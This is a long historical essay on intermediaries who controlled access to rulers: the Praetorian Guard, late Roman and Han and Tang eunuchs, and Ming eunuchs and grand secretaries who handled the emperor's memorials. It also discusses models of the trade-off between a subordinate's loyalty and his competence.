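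The Guard's share of imperial killings depends heavily on what one counts. Retief and Cilliers class 27 emperors who died before the Guard's abolition in 312 as murdered or executed. Guardsmen killed five of them: Caligula, Pertinax, Elagabalus, Pupienus and Balbinus. Galba makes a sixth if one blames the Guard for going over to Otho, which brings the share to 22 per cent. Ancient writers accused a prefect of joining the plot in six more cases (Domitian, Commodus, Caracalla, Gordian III, Gallienus and Numerian), and including these raises it to 44 per cent. The table behind *Digging through history* (2019), a hobbyist's analysis, is no help because it attributes Caligula's death to the Senate and lists Augustus as assassinated by his wife.

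Many of the other victims were killed by field armies or rival emperors. In *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, Christian and Elbourne (2018) found that low rainfall along the north-eastern frontier predicted more assassinations. They propose that hungry troops there mutinied, which weakened the emperor's support. If they are right, part of the danger even to an emperor in Rome began on the frontier.

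### Kingmakers who seldom governed

The Praetorian Guard had the greatest power an intermediary can have, that of removing a ruler and choosing the next one, but it seldom used that power to govern, although it is popularly seen as the real master of Rome. Its demands were mostly about pay, privileges and revenge. In AD 97, guardsmen besieged the emperor Nerva in his palace until he gave up the men who had killed Domitian, an emperor they had liked. They forced that decision on Nerva but then left him to rule. According to *The Life of Didius Julianus*, Julianus appointed the prefects whom the Guard recommended. This comes closer to control of the government, but he held power for only two months.

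Individual prefects came closer still. Sejanus controlled the emperor's letters as well as the soldiers. The letters gave him a say in ordinary business that threats of violence could not, because a soldier who frightens an emperor into signing one order can't easily supervise the hundreds that follow.

The frontier armies also limited the Guard's power, since it could decide who was emperor only as long as no larger army objected. Nerva responded to the siege by adopting Trajan, who commanded a large army on the Rhine, and Trajan got rid of the ringleaders. Otho, the Guard's choice in 69, lost his throne within three months to legions from the Rhine.

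Much of the Guard's bad reputation comes from senators such as Tacitus and Cassius Dio, who thought that choosing emperors was the Senate's business. Dio says openly that he feared Julianus, because Pertinax had honoured Dio and because Dio had often proved Julianus guilty of offences in court. Years later the Guard complained about Dio's strictness with the troops under his command, and the emperor advised him to spend his second consulship outside Rome. Dio was hardly a neutral witness, but his account of the auction also reflects badly on his own class, since both bidders were senators.

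### A new Guard with the same powers

When Severus reached Rome in 193, he ordered the guardsmen to leave their weapons in camp and come out to swear allegiance, as they did for festivals. They believed him, according to Herodian, and his troops surrounded them. Severus executed the killers of Pertinax, dismissed the rest and banished them from the area around Rome. He then filled the Guard with men from the legions.

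Vitellius, who defeated Otho, had tried something similar in 69, but many of the guardsmen he dismissed went on to fight for his rival Vespasian. Severus was more successful, and the Guard gave him no serious trouble during his 18-year reign. The new men had reason to be grateful to him because they owed him their places, and Islamic rulers later hoped for the same gratitude from slave soldiers. Severus also stationed a legion about 20 kilometres from the city, where it could act as a counterweight to the Guard.

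But he had left a large force in the same camp, under prefects with the same access to the emperor. One of them, Plautianus, became so powerful that Severus's son Caracalla brought about his death in 205. Another, Macrinus, had Caracalla killed in 217, while the emperor was on campaign in the East. Cassius Dio and Herodian both say that Caracalla did not read a warning about Macrinus in time because he had left his letters to someone else. In Dio's account, an official in Rome wrote to warn him that Macrinus might seize the throne, but the letter went first to Caracalla's mother in Antioch, whom he had asked to sort his letters and send on only the important ones. Macrinus learned from a different letter that he was in danger, and arranged for a soldier with a grudge to stab the emperor. In Herodian's account, Caracalla was about to drive a chariot and handed his unopened letters, including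 the warning, to Macrinus.

Macrinus became the first emperor who had never been a senator. The guardsmen fought hard for him, but he lasted only 14 months before soldiers in Syria replaced him with a boy, Elagabalus. The Guard killed Elagabalus in 222 and, within about two years, murdered its own prefect, Ulpian, though he had fled to the emperor for protection. In 238 it killed Pupienus and Balbinus, two emperors whom the Senate had chosen. Severus had made himself safe by replacing the Guard's members. This did little for his successors, because the new men were grateful to Severus himself and the Guard had as much power to kill an emperor as before.

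Constantine abolished the Guard altogether and wrecked its camp in 312, after defeating his rival Maxentius at the Milvian Bridge, outside Rome. The Guard had helped put Maxentius on the throne in 306 and fought for him to the end in that battle. New cavalry regiments became the emperors' bodyguards, but by then emperors seldom lived in Rome. The praetorian prefects kept their title, lost their troops and became the empire's most senior civilian administrators.

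## Han eunuchs: servants chosen because they depended on the ruler

In the century after Constantine broke up the Guard, Roman emperors came to rely heavily on the eunuchs who ran their private apartments. Most were foreigners and former slaves, since Roman law forbade castration on Roman soil. Yet chroniclers often claimed that the chief eunuch held the real power in the eastern empire. Hopkins (1963), in *Eunuchs in Politics in the Later Roman Empire*, tried to explain how such despised men became so important.

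Part of his answer is access. Elaborate ritual kept nearly everyone away from the emperor, but the grand chamberlain could walk in freely, and lesser chamberlains could gossip with the emperor while they did their chores. People paid for this connection. By the sixth century, a new governor of Asia owed the accountants of the bedchamber 63 gold coins, and an ordinary governor owed nine. Gerontius, a governor whom the emperor Theodosius accused of corruption, only just escaped by putting his whole fortune at the eunuchs' disposal.

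Emperors were competing for power with their own aristocrats, and they also chose eunuchs because a eunuch could hardly join that class or found a noble family, and could not take the throne. One ancient historian wrote that Eutropius, a grand chamberlain, had himself made consul because as a eunuch he could not become emperor. Eutropius fell in 399, the year of his consulship, and an official decree ordered his statues removed from every city so that they would not pollute the sight of viewers.

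A servant whom everybody despises can also take the blame for his master's decisions. Julian could not get an audience with his cousin, the emperor Constantius II. Hopkins notes that Julian never really knew whether the grand chamberlain was keeping him out or Constantius did not want to see him. That doubt would have been useful to an emperor who wanted to avoid his relatives.

Hopkins compares the eunuchs with the Court Jews, financiers who served German princes in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They too had free access to the ruler, took the blame for his unpopular measures and could fall from favor without warning. Contemporaries called both groups ambitious, greedy and oily. Since the Court Jews were not castrated, Hopkins concludes that the supposed character of eunuchs came from their social position. The sociologist Lewis Coser, who had written about the political uses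 of eunuchs in 1964, later generalized the comparison. Coser (1972) argues in *The Alien as a Servant of Power* that rulers who want to escape the restraints of nobles and bureaucrats tend to employ outsiders with no roots in the country.

This explains why a ruler would hire such people better than why he could trust them. A eunuch with no family or party behind him needed an emperor to serve, but not necessarily the current one. Cao Teng, a eunuch of the second century, served four emperors over some thirty years, and he could have survived a change of emperor more easily than a favourite general could.

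### The price of a loyal minister

A ruler who puts loyalty first may have to accept less able servants. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this trade-off in a model of dictators and their viziers, or chief ministers. In their model, a clever vizier is dangerous because he can tell which plots are likely to succeed, while a dull one is safer staying loyal because he can't.

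Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that plotters always need the vizier's help and that three plots in ten would succeed if he joined. He gains as much from joining a successful plot as he loses from joining a failed one. If he can't tell them apart, he refuses them all, because most would fail. Now suppose he judges nine plots in ten correctly. The plots he expects to succeed then do so 79 per cent of the time, so he joins them, and he brings down the ruler in 27 per cent of all plots. With these numbers, he stays loyal only if he judges fewer than 70 per cent of plots correctly.

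Suppose also that good judgement is just as useful in governing. A vizier who is right 90 per cent of the time is then worth 0.90 to a ruler who survives, one who is right 69 per cent of the time is worth 0.69, and a ruler who is overthrown gets nothing from either.

| | Able vizier | Mediocre vizier |
|---|---|---|
| A plot is certain | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| A plot is as likely as not | 0.78 | 0.69 |

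The endangered ruler does slightly better with the mediocre man, but the safer ruler should hire the talented one. Egorov and Sonin similarly expect weak and vulnerable dictators to sacrifice the most competence. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls their version a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts.

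In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), the political scientist Alexei Zakharov instead models how a subordinate's prospects elsewhere affect his loyalty. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his loyalty affects the dictator's chance of survival. An able man whom the next regime would gladly employ has less reason to exert himself for the current one.

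Eunuchs seemed to offer a way round the trade-off, since a ruler could hire a clever man whom few others would reward for treason. In the example above, even the vizier who is right 90 per cent of the time stays loyal if he would gain only a quarter as much from success as he would lose from failure. The arrangement works as long as rivals have little to offer the servant, and it gives him no reason to tell his master the truth.

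### The Secretariat and the private apartments

China's Han emperors had an *outer court*, made up of the regular ministries, and an *inner court* of personal attendants and household offices. For most of the Former Han (206 BC to AD 9), a single Chancellor headed the outer court. A reform in 8 BC put three officials in charge instead, later known as the Three Excellencies.

Emperor Guangwu, who founded the Later Han (AD 25 to 220), kept three Excellencies at the head of the government. Because they were equal in rank, none of them could dominate it. Guangwu had recent reason to fear ministers with too much power, because Wang Mang, a regent from a family related to the emperors by marriage, had taken the throne in AD 9. De Crespigny's *A Short History of the Later Han Dynasty* describes a degree of acquiescence in this from the political class. According to *The Administrative Structure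 of Later Han*, having three equal Excellencies suited energetic emperors and became dangerous under weaker ones.

Much of the Excellencies' influence passed to the Imperial Secretariat. It formally belonged to the minister who looked after the emperor's food, clothes and palaces, and its director was a fairly junior official. The Han ranked officials by a nominal salary in measures of grain, and the director's was 1,000, compared with 10,000 for an Excellency. But the Secretariat's clerks handled petitions and official correspondence, and they drew up edicts and appointments. A document they prepared and the emperor endorsed was normally enough to dismiss even the most senior minister. By the second century the Secretariat was deeply involved in policy, and anybody planning a coup needed to control it.

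The Secretariat's staff were ordinary officials. Eunuchs worked closer to the emperor, in his private apartments. Guangwu had appointed about ten of them to carry messages to the outer court, and later emperors appointed many more. The number of senior eunuchs, called Regular Attendants, rose from four to ten or more. Uncastrated courtiers called Palace Attendants had full access to the palace until Emperor He, who reigned from 88 to 106, withdrew it. The Secretariat's staff could write edicts, but they increasingly depended on eunuchs to find out what the emperor wanted.

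People in the Former Han already understood that closeness to the emperor was profitable and dangerous. The tomb of a local official buried in about 142 BC contained a diagram of five concentric rings, with two sets of instructions. One path towards the centre brought increasing rewards and ended with acting in the ruler's stead, while the other led through fines and mutilation to death. Most scholars connect the diagram with divination or the calendar, but Habberstad (2014), in *Courtly Institutions, Status, and Politics in Early Imperial China*, thinks it was a board game.

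### Did attendants keep turning into ministers?

The Secretariat's rise is the first step in a pattern that historians associate with the Japanese scholar Wada Sei, who argued that Chinese emperors repeatedly bypassed their chief ministers by working through personal attendants. The attendants' posts gained power and duties until they became the new chief ministries. Later emperors found these too strong or too slow and turned to new attendants.

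Several offices followed this path.

| Office | Early form | Later form |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial Secretariat | Han palace clerks | Executive branch of the Tang government |
| Palace Attendants | Companions of the Han emperors | Heads of the Tang Chancellery, which reviewed policy |
| Commissioners for State Secrets | Tang eunuchs who handled state papers | Heads of the Song dynasty's military ministry |

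The pattern lasted for more than a thousand years, continuing under the Tang dynasty (618 to 907) and the Song (960 to 1279). The Ming Grand Secretaries, who began as the emperor's literary assistants, partly followed it too.

Wada's proposed motive is harder to confirm. The Palace Secretariat, which drafted edicts under the Tang, grew up in the third century under the Wei, the dynasty that replaced the Han. New rulers building their own staff had reasons to create such an office even if no minister was obstructing them. Generals related to the emperor by marriage, who were hardly personal servants, took control of the Han Secretariat during several regencies. The Qing dynasty's Grand Council, which began as a small group of advisers in about 1730, remained an inner-court body almost until the dynasty fell in 1912. Tracing the great ministries back to their origins also leaves out the household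 offices that never became powerful. The emperor's cooks and doctors were close to him too, but their departments did not take over the government.

The pattern also concerns posts more than the people in them. Tang eunuchs made the post of Commissioner for State Secrets powerful, but they were long dead by the time the commissioners became regular ministers under the Song, when civil officials usually held the post. An emperor who promoted his attendants' offices in this way might increase his own power for a generation, and the promotion did not mean that the attendants had taken power from him.

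### From the fall of Liang Ji to Dong Zhuo

Emperors of the Later Han often came to the throne as children. The dowager empress then ruled as regent, usually with her father or brother as General-in-Chief. By the time a boy emperor grew up and wanted to govern, her relatives controlled the ministries and often the Secretariat. The eunuchs were among the few men he could talk to alone.

Eunuchs expected rewards for their service. In 125 a group of them put Emperor Shun on the throne by force, and he made nineteen of them marquises. He later let eunuchs adopt a son who could inherit their titles and estates. *Power emasculated* (Hoeckelmann 2020) dates this change to about 129, though other historians give 135. The change weakened one of the main reasons for trusting eunuchs, since they could now build up fortunes for heirs. They also had brothers and nephews, some of whom obtained provincial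 posts.

Emperor Huan came to the throne in 146, aged about fourteen. His predecessor, another child, had reportedly called the General-in-Chief, Liang Ji, a bully and died of poison soon afterwards. One of Liang Ji's sisters was the dowager regent, and another became Huan's empress. De Crespigny explains in *Ladies of the Court of Emperor Huan of Han* that the family kept control through this marriage after the dowager died in 150. When the empress died in 159, Huan moved against the Liangs. He is said to have asked a eunuch in the lavatory which of the attendants hated them, presumably because Liang Ji's informers could hear him everywhere else.

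Five eunuchs joined him. Huan had the Secretariat's officials arm themselves, guard their offices and collect the tallies used to authorise orders. About a thousand guards and grooms then surrounded Liang Ji's mansion, and he and his wife killed themselves the same day. Huan made the five eunuchs marquises. He had regained real authority by using intermediaries whom Liang Ji did not control, much as Tiberius had against Sejanus.

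The eunuchs' relatives and clients soon became notorious, and some officials punished them severely, in a few cases executing people despite an amnesty. In 166 the eunuchs' allies accused these officials of forming a faction with students at the Imperial University. Huan ordered the arrest of about two hundred men, and eunuchs held some of them in a prison inside the palace. He released them the following year but barred them from office, in the first of the two *proscriptions*.

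Huan died a few months later without a son, and his widow, the Dowager Dou, chose a boy of about twelve to succeed him as Emperor Ling. In 168 her father, Dou Wu, petitioned her in writing to approve the arrest of the leading eunuchs. Eunuchs handled the petition, and one of them opened it. That night they seized the young emperor and the dowager's seal, and forced the Secretariat's clerks at sword point to write edicts. One edict ordered Zhang Huan, a general who had just returned from the frontier and knew nothing of the dispute, to march against Dou Wu as a rebel. Dou Wu had soldiers of his own, but by morning most had deserted him, and he killed himself.

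The second proscription followed in 169. When the eunuch Cao Jie and his allies asked for the arrest of the "faction", the thirteen-year-old emperor reportedly had to ask what the word meant and what its members had done wrong. He was told that they wanted to seize the state, and he approved the request. More than a hundred men died, and the government banned hundreds more from office. It lifted the ban only in 184, during a great peasant rebellion, because it feared that the excluded families would join the rebels.

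In 188 Ling created a private army and put a eunuch, Jian Shi, in command. Ling died the next year, and his brother-in-law, the General-in-Chief He Jin, executed Jian Shi and took over his troops. He Jin's officers urged him to kill the other leading eunuchs. His sister, now the dowager regent, refused to allow it, so he summoned frontier generals to the capital to frighten her. Cao Cao, then an officer there, is supposed to have objected that a single gaoler could deal with the ringleaders.

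In September 189 the eunuchs lured He Jin into the palace with a false summons from his sister and beheaded him. They then drafted an edict replacing the officials who controlled the capital. When the Secretariat's staff hesitated and asked to consult He Jin, a eunuch threw them his head. The same method had worked in 168, but this time the soldiers outside did not wait for an edict. He Jin's officers set fire to the palace gates and killed more than two thousand people, including some men who were not eunuchs but had no beards. A few eunuchs took the new emperor, a boy, and fled towards the Yellow River. When their pursuers caught up, the eunuchs drowned themselves.

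Dong Zhuo, one of the generals He Jin had summoned, met the boy on the road and escorted him home. Within days Dong Zhuo had deposed him and enthroned the boy's eight-year-old half-brother, Emperor Xian. Xian spent the next thirty years under one warlord or another and gave up the throne in 220 to a son of Cao Cao. Cao Cao's father was the adopted son of the eunuch Cao Teng.

### Eunuchs with an army

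The Han eunuchs could direct other people's soldiers only as long as those soldiers believed the edicts, whereas the Tang eunuchs had soldiers of their own. Between 755 and 763, the rebellion of An Lushan, a frontier commander, nearly destroyed the Tang dynasty. According to Hoeckelmann, in *Celibate, but not childless*, most commanders avoided committing to a side when new trouble broke out in 763. The eunuch Yu Chao'en was supervising a frontier force called the Army of Divine Strategies. He took charge of it and escorted the emperor back to the capital, and the army then moved into the palace.

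At first the emperor could still get rid of the palace army's commander, and he had Yu killed in 770. But by the early ninth century the eunuchs were much more secure. Two commanded the palace army, and two more, the Commissioners for State Secrets, handled the papers passing between the emperor and his ministers. The commissioners could read the ministers' proposals and later issued edicts themselves. Other eunuchs supervised the provincial armies. The poet and official Du Mu remarked that these supervisors came from the top palace posts and later returned to them.

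Adoption sustained the eunuch system, but it also gave families to servants whom rulers had chosen because they had none. In 791 the emperor allowed each senior eunuch to adopt one son, who had to be under ten and from the eunuch's own lineage. Yang Fugong, a powerful eunuch at the end of the dynasty, adopted six hundred sons, many of them army officers.

The Sweet Dew incident, which Teacup Media's *Eunuchs in Chinese History (Part 2)* dates to 14 December 835, showed how valuable the army was to the eunuchs. Emperor Wenzong and some of his officials planned to kill the leading eunuchs by sending them to inspect a supposed miracle, sweet dew on a tree, in a courtyard where armed men were hiding. The eunuchs saw the men, hurried the emperor back into the inner palace and sent out the army, which killed more than a thousand people, including the chief ministers. Wenzong later said he was worse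 off than Emperor Xian of Han, who had at least been controlled by powerful lords rather than household slaves.

Huan had turned one set of intermediaries against another, but Wenzong failed when he tried the same thing, because the eunuchs he wanted to remove also commanded the nearest troops. Eunuchs killed at least one emperor in the 820s, and by a traditional Chinese count they put seven of the eight emperors from 820 to 888 on the throne. In 900 they locked up Emperor Zhaozong and passed him food through a hole in the wall. Unlike Rome's Praetorian Guard, they could choose the ruler and then go on handling his papers.

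Even so, the eunuchs did not control every emperor they chose. Yang Fugong helped to enthrone Zhaozong, but Zhaozong drove him out of the capital in 891, and Yang complained bitterly that the emperor, whom he regarded as his pupil, was ungrateful. The palace army also could not resist the largest provincial forces. In 903 the military governor Zhu Wen had all but about thirty of the several thousand eunuchs killed. As in 189, the general who profited from the eunuchs' destruction was more dangerous to the throne than they had been. Zhu murdered Zhaozong in 904 and ended the dynasty in 907.

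### Instruments or masters?

Nearly everything written about these events comes from scholar-officials, who competed with eunuchs for influence and sometimes died at their hands. It was easier for them to write that eunuchs had misled an emperor than that he was greedy or vindictive. *Transboundary Bodies* observes that Chinese writers regularly blamed eunuchs for the fall of dynasties. Hopkins similarly worries that Byzantine historians may have used eunuchs as "convenient personal pegs" on which to hang historical causes.

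Emperor Ling illustrates the difficulty. According to the official history, he called one leading eunuch his father and another his mother. The eunuchs, afraid that he would see how grand their houses were, are also said to have told him that his people would scatter if he climbed a high tower. If this is true, they controlled even what he could see from his own palace. But Ling also had his own reasons to keep them, since they helped him sell government offices and keep the money in his own treasury. He could destroy a particular eunuch, but the eunuchs as a group recovered. In 179 he let an official arrest Wang Fu, one of the most powerful eunuchs, who died under torture with his adopted sons. Other eunuchs then persuaded Ling to transfer the official, whom they later had killed.

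Epitaphs provide a partial check on the official histories for the Tang. Hoeckelmann counts 72 surviving epitaphs of eunuchs from the Tang and the decades after it, and 21 of their wives and daughters, while only 15 to 20 Tang eunuchs have biographies in the histories. The epitaphs suggest that many eunuchs came from families around the capital who sent sons to the palace, and that some high-ranking ones belonged to branches of the great clans. This undermines the idea that eunuchs had no connections, which was part of the case for employing them. But epitaphs are written to praise the dead, and these never mention castration, so they are unlikely to describe a murder or a forged edict.

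On this evidence, when an adult emperor governed and the eunuchs had no army, they served him more often than they controlled him. Huan used them to overthrow Liang Ji, and in 165, when officials accused some of the surviving marquises, he let one be driven to suicide and demoted another. One night in 168, however, the eunuchs took over the child emperor Ling's authority to save themselves, and they governed in his name for several years. Whether this became a lasting usurpation depends on how much Ling decided as an adult, which is hard to judge because the sources are hostile. The late Tang is a much clearer case, because emperors tried to remove the eunuchs and could not.

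Even in the late Tang, eunuchs who usurped the emperor's power may have helped to preserve his dynasty. Hoeckelmann argues that the eunuchs from great clans, and the many posts created for them, made the late Tang more stable. The palace army gave emperors some protection against provincial governors who had become nearly independent, and the dynasty lasted almost 150 years after An Lushan's rebellion. It fell only four years after the eunuchs were massacred, although Zhu Wen was by then so strong that he might have overthrown it anyway.

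## Ming eunuchs and control of the emperor's paperwork

The Hongwu emperor, who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, often condemned the power that eunuchs had held under the Han and Tang. But he was most alarmed by his chancellor, Hu Weiyong, who headed the Secretariat, the office above all the ministries. In 1380 the emperor executed Hu for plotting to seize the throne and abolished the Secretariat. He later ordered the death penalty for anyone who proposed appointing another chancellor.

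He also divided the military command into five and left the Censorate, which watched over other officials, without a head until 1383. These changes kept any official from gaining control of the whole army or the whole administration, but the emperor had to coordinate the agencies himself. According to Hucker's *The Ming Dynasty* (1978), he had dealt with three top agencies before the changes and had twenty-three by 1382.

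The Hongwu emperor is often said to have received 1,660 *memorials*, or written reports and requests to the throne, on 3,391 separate matters in eight days of 1384. Hucker gives the same totals for ten days, and *Perpetual Happiness*, a biography of the later Yongle emperor, gives 1,160 and 3,290, also for ten days.

| Version | Memorials a day | Matters a day |
|---|---|---|
| Eight days of 1384 | 208 | 424 |
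| Hucker | 166 | 339 |
| *Perpetual Happiness* | 116 | 329 |

The difference between these versions matters little in practice. An emperor who spent twelve hours a day only on these matters would have had about two minutes for each, and Hongwu also held three audiences a day.

He soon looked for help. In 1382 he appointed several scholars of modest rank as *grand secretaries*, who nominally tutored his heir but in practice advised the emperor. He still made the decisions, but few of his successors were willing to work as hard.

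### The path of a memorial

By the late sixteenth century, an emperor could govern without meeting his ministers. In *外廷、內府與科道* ("The outer court, the inner palace and the censors"), Fang Zhiyuan (2025) describes the offices that handled the emperor's papers, which might include a provincial official's request for lower taxes after a flood.

1. The Office of Transmission in the capital receives his memorial. Hongwu had created this office so that the chancellor could not block reports, and officials in the provinces had to use it. Its staff originally opened sealed memorials only in front of the emperor, but later they opened them in their own office, where they could delay one or warn a person it accused.
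2. Eunuchs from the palace's document office collect the day's memorials. They also take in those that officials in the capital hand over at a palace gate. A eunuch can hold a memorial back, or choose the moment at which the emperor sees it.
3. A grand secretary writes a short draft reply and pastes it to the front of the memorial. He can slant the reply to suit himself. But he may not have seen the emperor for years, so he may have to rely on eunuchs to tell him what the emperor wants.
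4. The memorial goes back into the palace for a decision. The emperor, or a eunuch acting for him, writes the reply on it in red ink, which marks it as the emperor's own. The eunuch is supposed to copy the grand secretary's draft and to return it if it needs changes. He can instead reword it, or endorse it without showing it to the emperor.
5. The endorsed memorial goes out to the Offices of Scrutiny, where junior officials examine it before the responsible ministry acts on it. They can send back an order they consider improper, which at least delays it.

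Eunuchs could also invent a decision without waiting for a memorial. Officials protested fiercely against these "palace edicts", which came from the inner palace with no draft from the Grand Secretariat. The military appointments bureau had the right to ask the emperor to confirm any appointment it received by palace edict. But its request would normally have passed through the eunuchs, unless an official could speak to the emperor in person.

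*Dilemmas of Empire* (Wang 2017) describes how the Ming government tried to prevent forgery with a system of repetitive documents and matching tallies that required a great deal of paper and labour. Before an imperial seal could be used, an outer-court office had to apply and a eunuch directorate had to ask the emperor. Palace women kept the seals. These checks could prove that an order had come from the palace, but not that the emperor had decided it. The eunuch who supervised the memorials also had charge of the palace's tallies.

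An official who received no reply to a memorial about a flood could not be sure whether a eunuch had put it aside or the emperor had ignored it. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, ignored so many memorials that large numbers of government posts stayed empty.

### How eunuchs came to hold the red brush

Hongwu warned that a ruler who used eunuchs as his eyes and ears would go blind and deaf. He thought eunuchs should fear the law and never have the chance to earn merit. According to *Studies of Directorate of Ceremonial in the Late Ming Dynasty*, he put up an iron plaque in the palace forbidding them to interfere in politics. Yet he kept creating eunuch offices and raising their rank. Fang thinks he wanted an organisation inside the palace that could balance the ministries.

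Hucker writes that Hongwu insisted on keeping eunuchs illiterate, but many of them could already read when Yongle seized the throne in 1402. Yongle gave some of them tutors. In 1426 his grandson, the Xuande emperor, opened a school for eunuchs in the palace, and in 1432 he appointed ten educated eunuchs to handle his private paperwork. At about the same time, grand secretaries began pasting draft replies onto memorials. Both changes saved the emperor work, and together they let him leave it to others.

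The use of written drafts mattered in 1435, when the seven-year-old Zhengtong emperor came to the throne. He was too young to argue about policy with ministers, but someone could put a draft in front of him to approve. His grandmother and three experienced grand secretaries directed the government at first. As they died or lost influence in the 1440s, the eunuch Wang Zhen came to dominate it.

Wang ran the Directorate of Ceremonial, which had begun as one of many household offices and eventually displaced another directorate as the most senior. One of its eunuchs held its seal and managed the memorials, while others, called brush-holders, wrote the endorsements. Liu Ruoyu, a eunuch of the 1620s whose memoir is a main source on these offices, recalled that the emperor endorsed a few memorials himself each day and the eunuchs endorsed the rest.

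The school supplied many of the Directorate's leaders. *A Ming Confucian's World*, a translation of notes by a fifteenth-century official, describes how some pupils got there. Men who had castrated themselves in the hope of palace jobs could end up in a frontier garrison instead. After an amnesty, they grew vegetables in an imperial garden until a palace post opened, and the cleverest might then go to school. The official wanted to stop men from castrating themselves, but he thought highly of the eunuchs who rose in this way.

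From the 1450s the eunuchs' teachers came from the Hanlin Academy, whose scholars also filled nearly all the posts of grand secretary. Fang reports that 29 of the 69 known teachers later joined the Grand Secretariat, including all three appointed in 1598. Former pupils close to the emperor probably helped some of them, but ambitious Hanlin scholars had a good chance of promotion anyway, so the figure overstates the advantage of teaching. Those who became grand secretaries also benefited from having former pupils in the palace.

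Eunuchs also ran the secret police. Yongle founded the Eastern Depot in 1420, and a second agency, the Western Depot, followed in 1477. Working with the Embroidered-uniform Guard, the emperor's bodyguard, they arrested and tortured people without involving the ordinary courts. One of the brush-holders usually directed the Eastern Depot, so an official who accused a eunuch of altering an edict might be arrested by that eunuch's colleague.

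### A minister and a eunuch who needed each other

A grand secretary's draft was only a suggestion until someone endorsed it in red, and a eunuch who endorsed orders without a draft could expect protests. Each could obstruct the other, so both had reasons to cooperate. Hucker considers this collaboration normal from about the 1430s onward and says it often involved a sincere wish to keep the government working.

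Zhang Juzheng and Feng Bao had the most productive of these partnerships. Wanli became emperor in 1572, at the age of eight. Gao Gong, the senior grand secretary, proposed returning some of the Directorate's power to the Grand Secretariat. Feng, who headed the Directorate, turned the emperor's mother and the senior dowager against Gao. They dismissed him, and Zhang took his place.

For the next ten years Zhang wrote the drafts and Feng handled the endorsements, with the support of the emperor's mother. Zhang ordered a new survey of the country's farmland, collected taxes more strictly and made officials account for work they had left undone. He had no legal authority over the ministries, because grand secretaries were formally only advisers. Without Feng, he could not have been sure that his drafts would become orders.

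The partnership ended when Zhang died in July 1582. About six months later Wanli, now nineteen, banished Feng to Nanjing and seized his property, and in 1584 he confiscated the property of Zhang's family. Zhang and Feng had governed well in many respects, but the emperor had come to resent his former guardians.

### Liu Jin and Wei Zhongxian

The Zhengde emperor came to the throne in 1505, aged thirteen. Liu Jin was one of eight eunuchs, later called the Eight Tigers, who had entertained him when he was a prince. In 1506 senior officials asked the emperor to execute all eight, and he nearly gave in. The eunuchs went to him at night and wept, and he put Liu in charge of the Directorate of Ceremonial instead. Two of the three grand secretaries left office.

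According to the official *History of Ming*, compiled under the next dynasty, Liu deliberately brought papers to the emperor when the emperor was amusing himself. The emperor waved him away and asked what he employed Liu for, and after that Liu decided matters without consulting him. Officials had to give Liu a copy of each memorial before they submitted the original to the Office of Transmission, so Liu knew what it said before the emperor did.

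Liu held power for about four years. In 1510 a prince rebelled in the north-west and gave Liu's crimes as his reason. Zhang Yong, another of the eight, went to deal with the revolt, and the official commanding the campaign persuaded him to turn on Liu. In the capital that September, Zhang Yong waited until Liu had left a banquet, then handed the emperor a list of accusations. Soldiers arrested Liu that night. The emperor at first meant only to exile him, but changed his mind when searchers reported finding weapons in Liu's house. He had Liu slowly executed in public about two weeks after the arrest. The emperor then gave the Directorate to two more of the Tigers, according to *Eight Tigers*.

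Wei Zhongxian rose even higher under the Tianqi emperor, who came to the throne in 1620 at fourteen and preferred carpentry to government. Wei was close to the emperor's former nurse. The *History of Ming* says that Wei couldn't read, which should have kept him out of the Directorate, but he became a brush-holder, with others reading for him, and took over the Eastern Depot.

In 1624 an official named Yang Lian accused Wei of twenty-four crimes in a memorial to the emperor. The emperor told Wang Tiqian, who held the Directorate's seal, to read it aloud. Wang, an ally of Wei's, is said to have left out the most damaging passages, so the emperor may not have heard them even though the memorial reached him.

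Yang belonged to the Donglin, a faction of officials who wanted a moral revival of the government. In 1625 the authorities arrested him and other leading members, and many of them died under torture. According to Hucker, the government's blacklist named more than 700 officials. Grand secretaries wrote edicts in the joint name of the emperor and the "Depot Minister", and officials around the country built temples to Wei while he was still alive.

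The *History of Ming* says that Wei, like Liu, brought papers while the emperor was busy with his hobby and was told to deal with them. The story may be true of both men, or historians may have found it a convenient way to explain how an emperor lost control. *Blood and History in China* (Dardess 2002) describes the purge as the work of the emperor as well as Wei, and says that the Donglin's opponents among the officials rallied behind the eunuch. They had their own scores to settle, and Wei could get their proposals approved.

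The Tianqi emperor died on 30 September 1627, leaving no son. His sixteen-year-old brother, the Chongzhen emperor, kept Wei on for some weeks while officials tested whether it was safe to attack him. In December he ordered Wei out of the capital and then sent men to arrest him. Wei hanged himself on the road, less than eleven weeks after his protector's death. (Dardess dates the suicide to 1628.)

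### Was this usurpation?

Eunuchs made many decisions that their emperors knew nothing about. The historian Robert Crawford, whom Hucker quotes, concludes that in many periods edicts really came from the most powerful eunuch. An emperor could not countermand an order if he did not know that someone had changed it. Some eunuchs also seriously harmed their emperors. In 1449 Wang Zhen led the Zhengtong emperor on a needless campaign against the Mongols, who destroyed the army and captured the emperor.

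Many emperors wanted someone else to do their work, but after the chancellorship was abolished in 1380, nobody had the legal right to do it. A chancellor could have governed openly in the emperor's place. Hucker argues that under idle emperors, grand secretaries and eunuchs had little choice but to exceed their powers to keep the government functioning, even though people would later call them usurpers. The seventeenth-century scholar Huang Zongxi and the modern historian Qian Mu both regarded the loss of the chancellorship as a disaster for this reason.

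The offices left vacant under the Wanli emperor are also evidence that eunuchs could not decide whatever they liked. If they could, they would presumably have sold these valuable posts. Instead, memorials about appointments went unanswered for years because the emperor would not deal with them. The Jiajing emperor, who reigned from 1521 to 1566, lived in seclusion for two decades. Hucker says the emperor left all decisions to a grand secretary. But he also exchanged secret memorials with chosen officials, and some historians believe he kept firm control this way.

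Liu Jin went well beyond gatekeeping, because he made decisions in the emperor's name and the emperor would not have noticed a changed order. But the emperor could still destroy him overnight, so he never held power securely enough to count as a usurper. Wei is harder to classify, because the Tianqi emperor never tried to remove him. The Directorate comes closest to a lasting transfer of authority, since its eunuchs held the red brush for some two centuries. But they used it on behalf of emperors who could take it back, and a few conscientious emperors did much of the work themselves.

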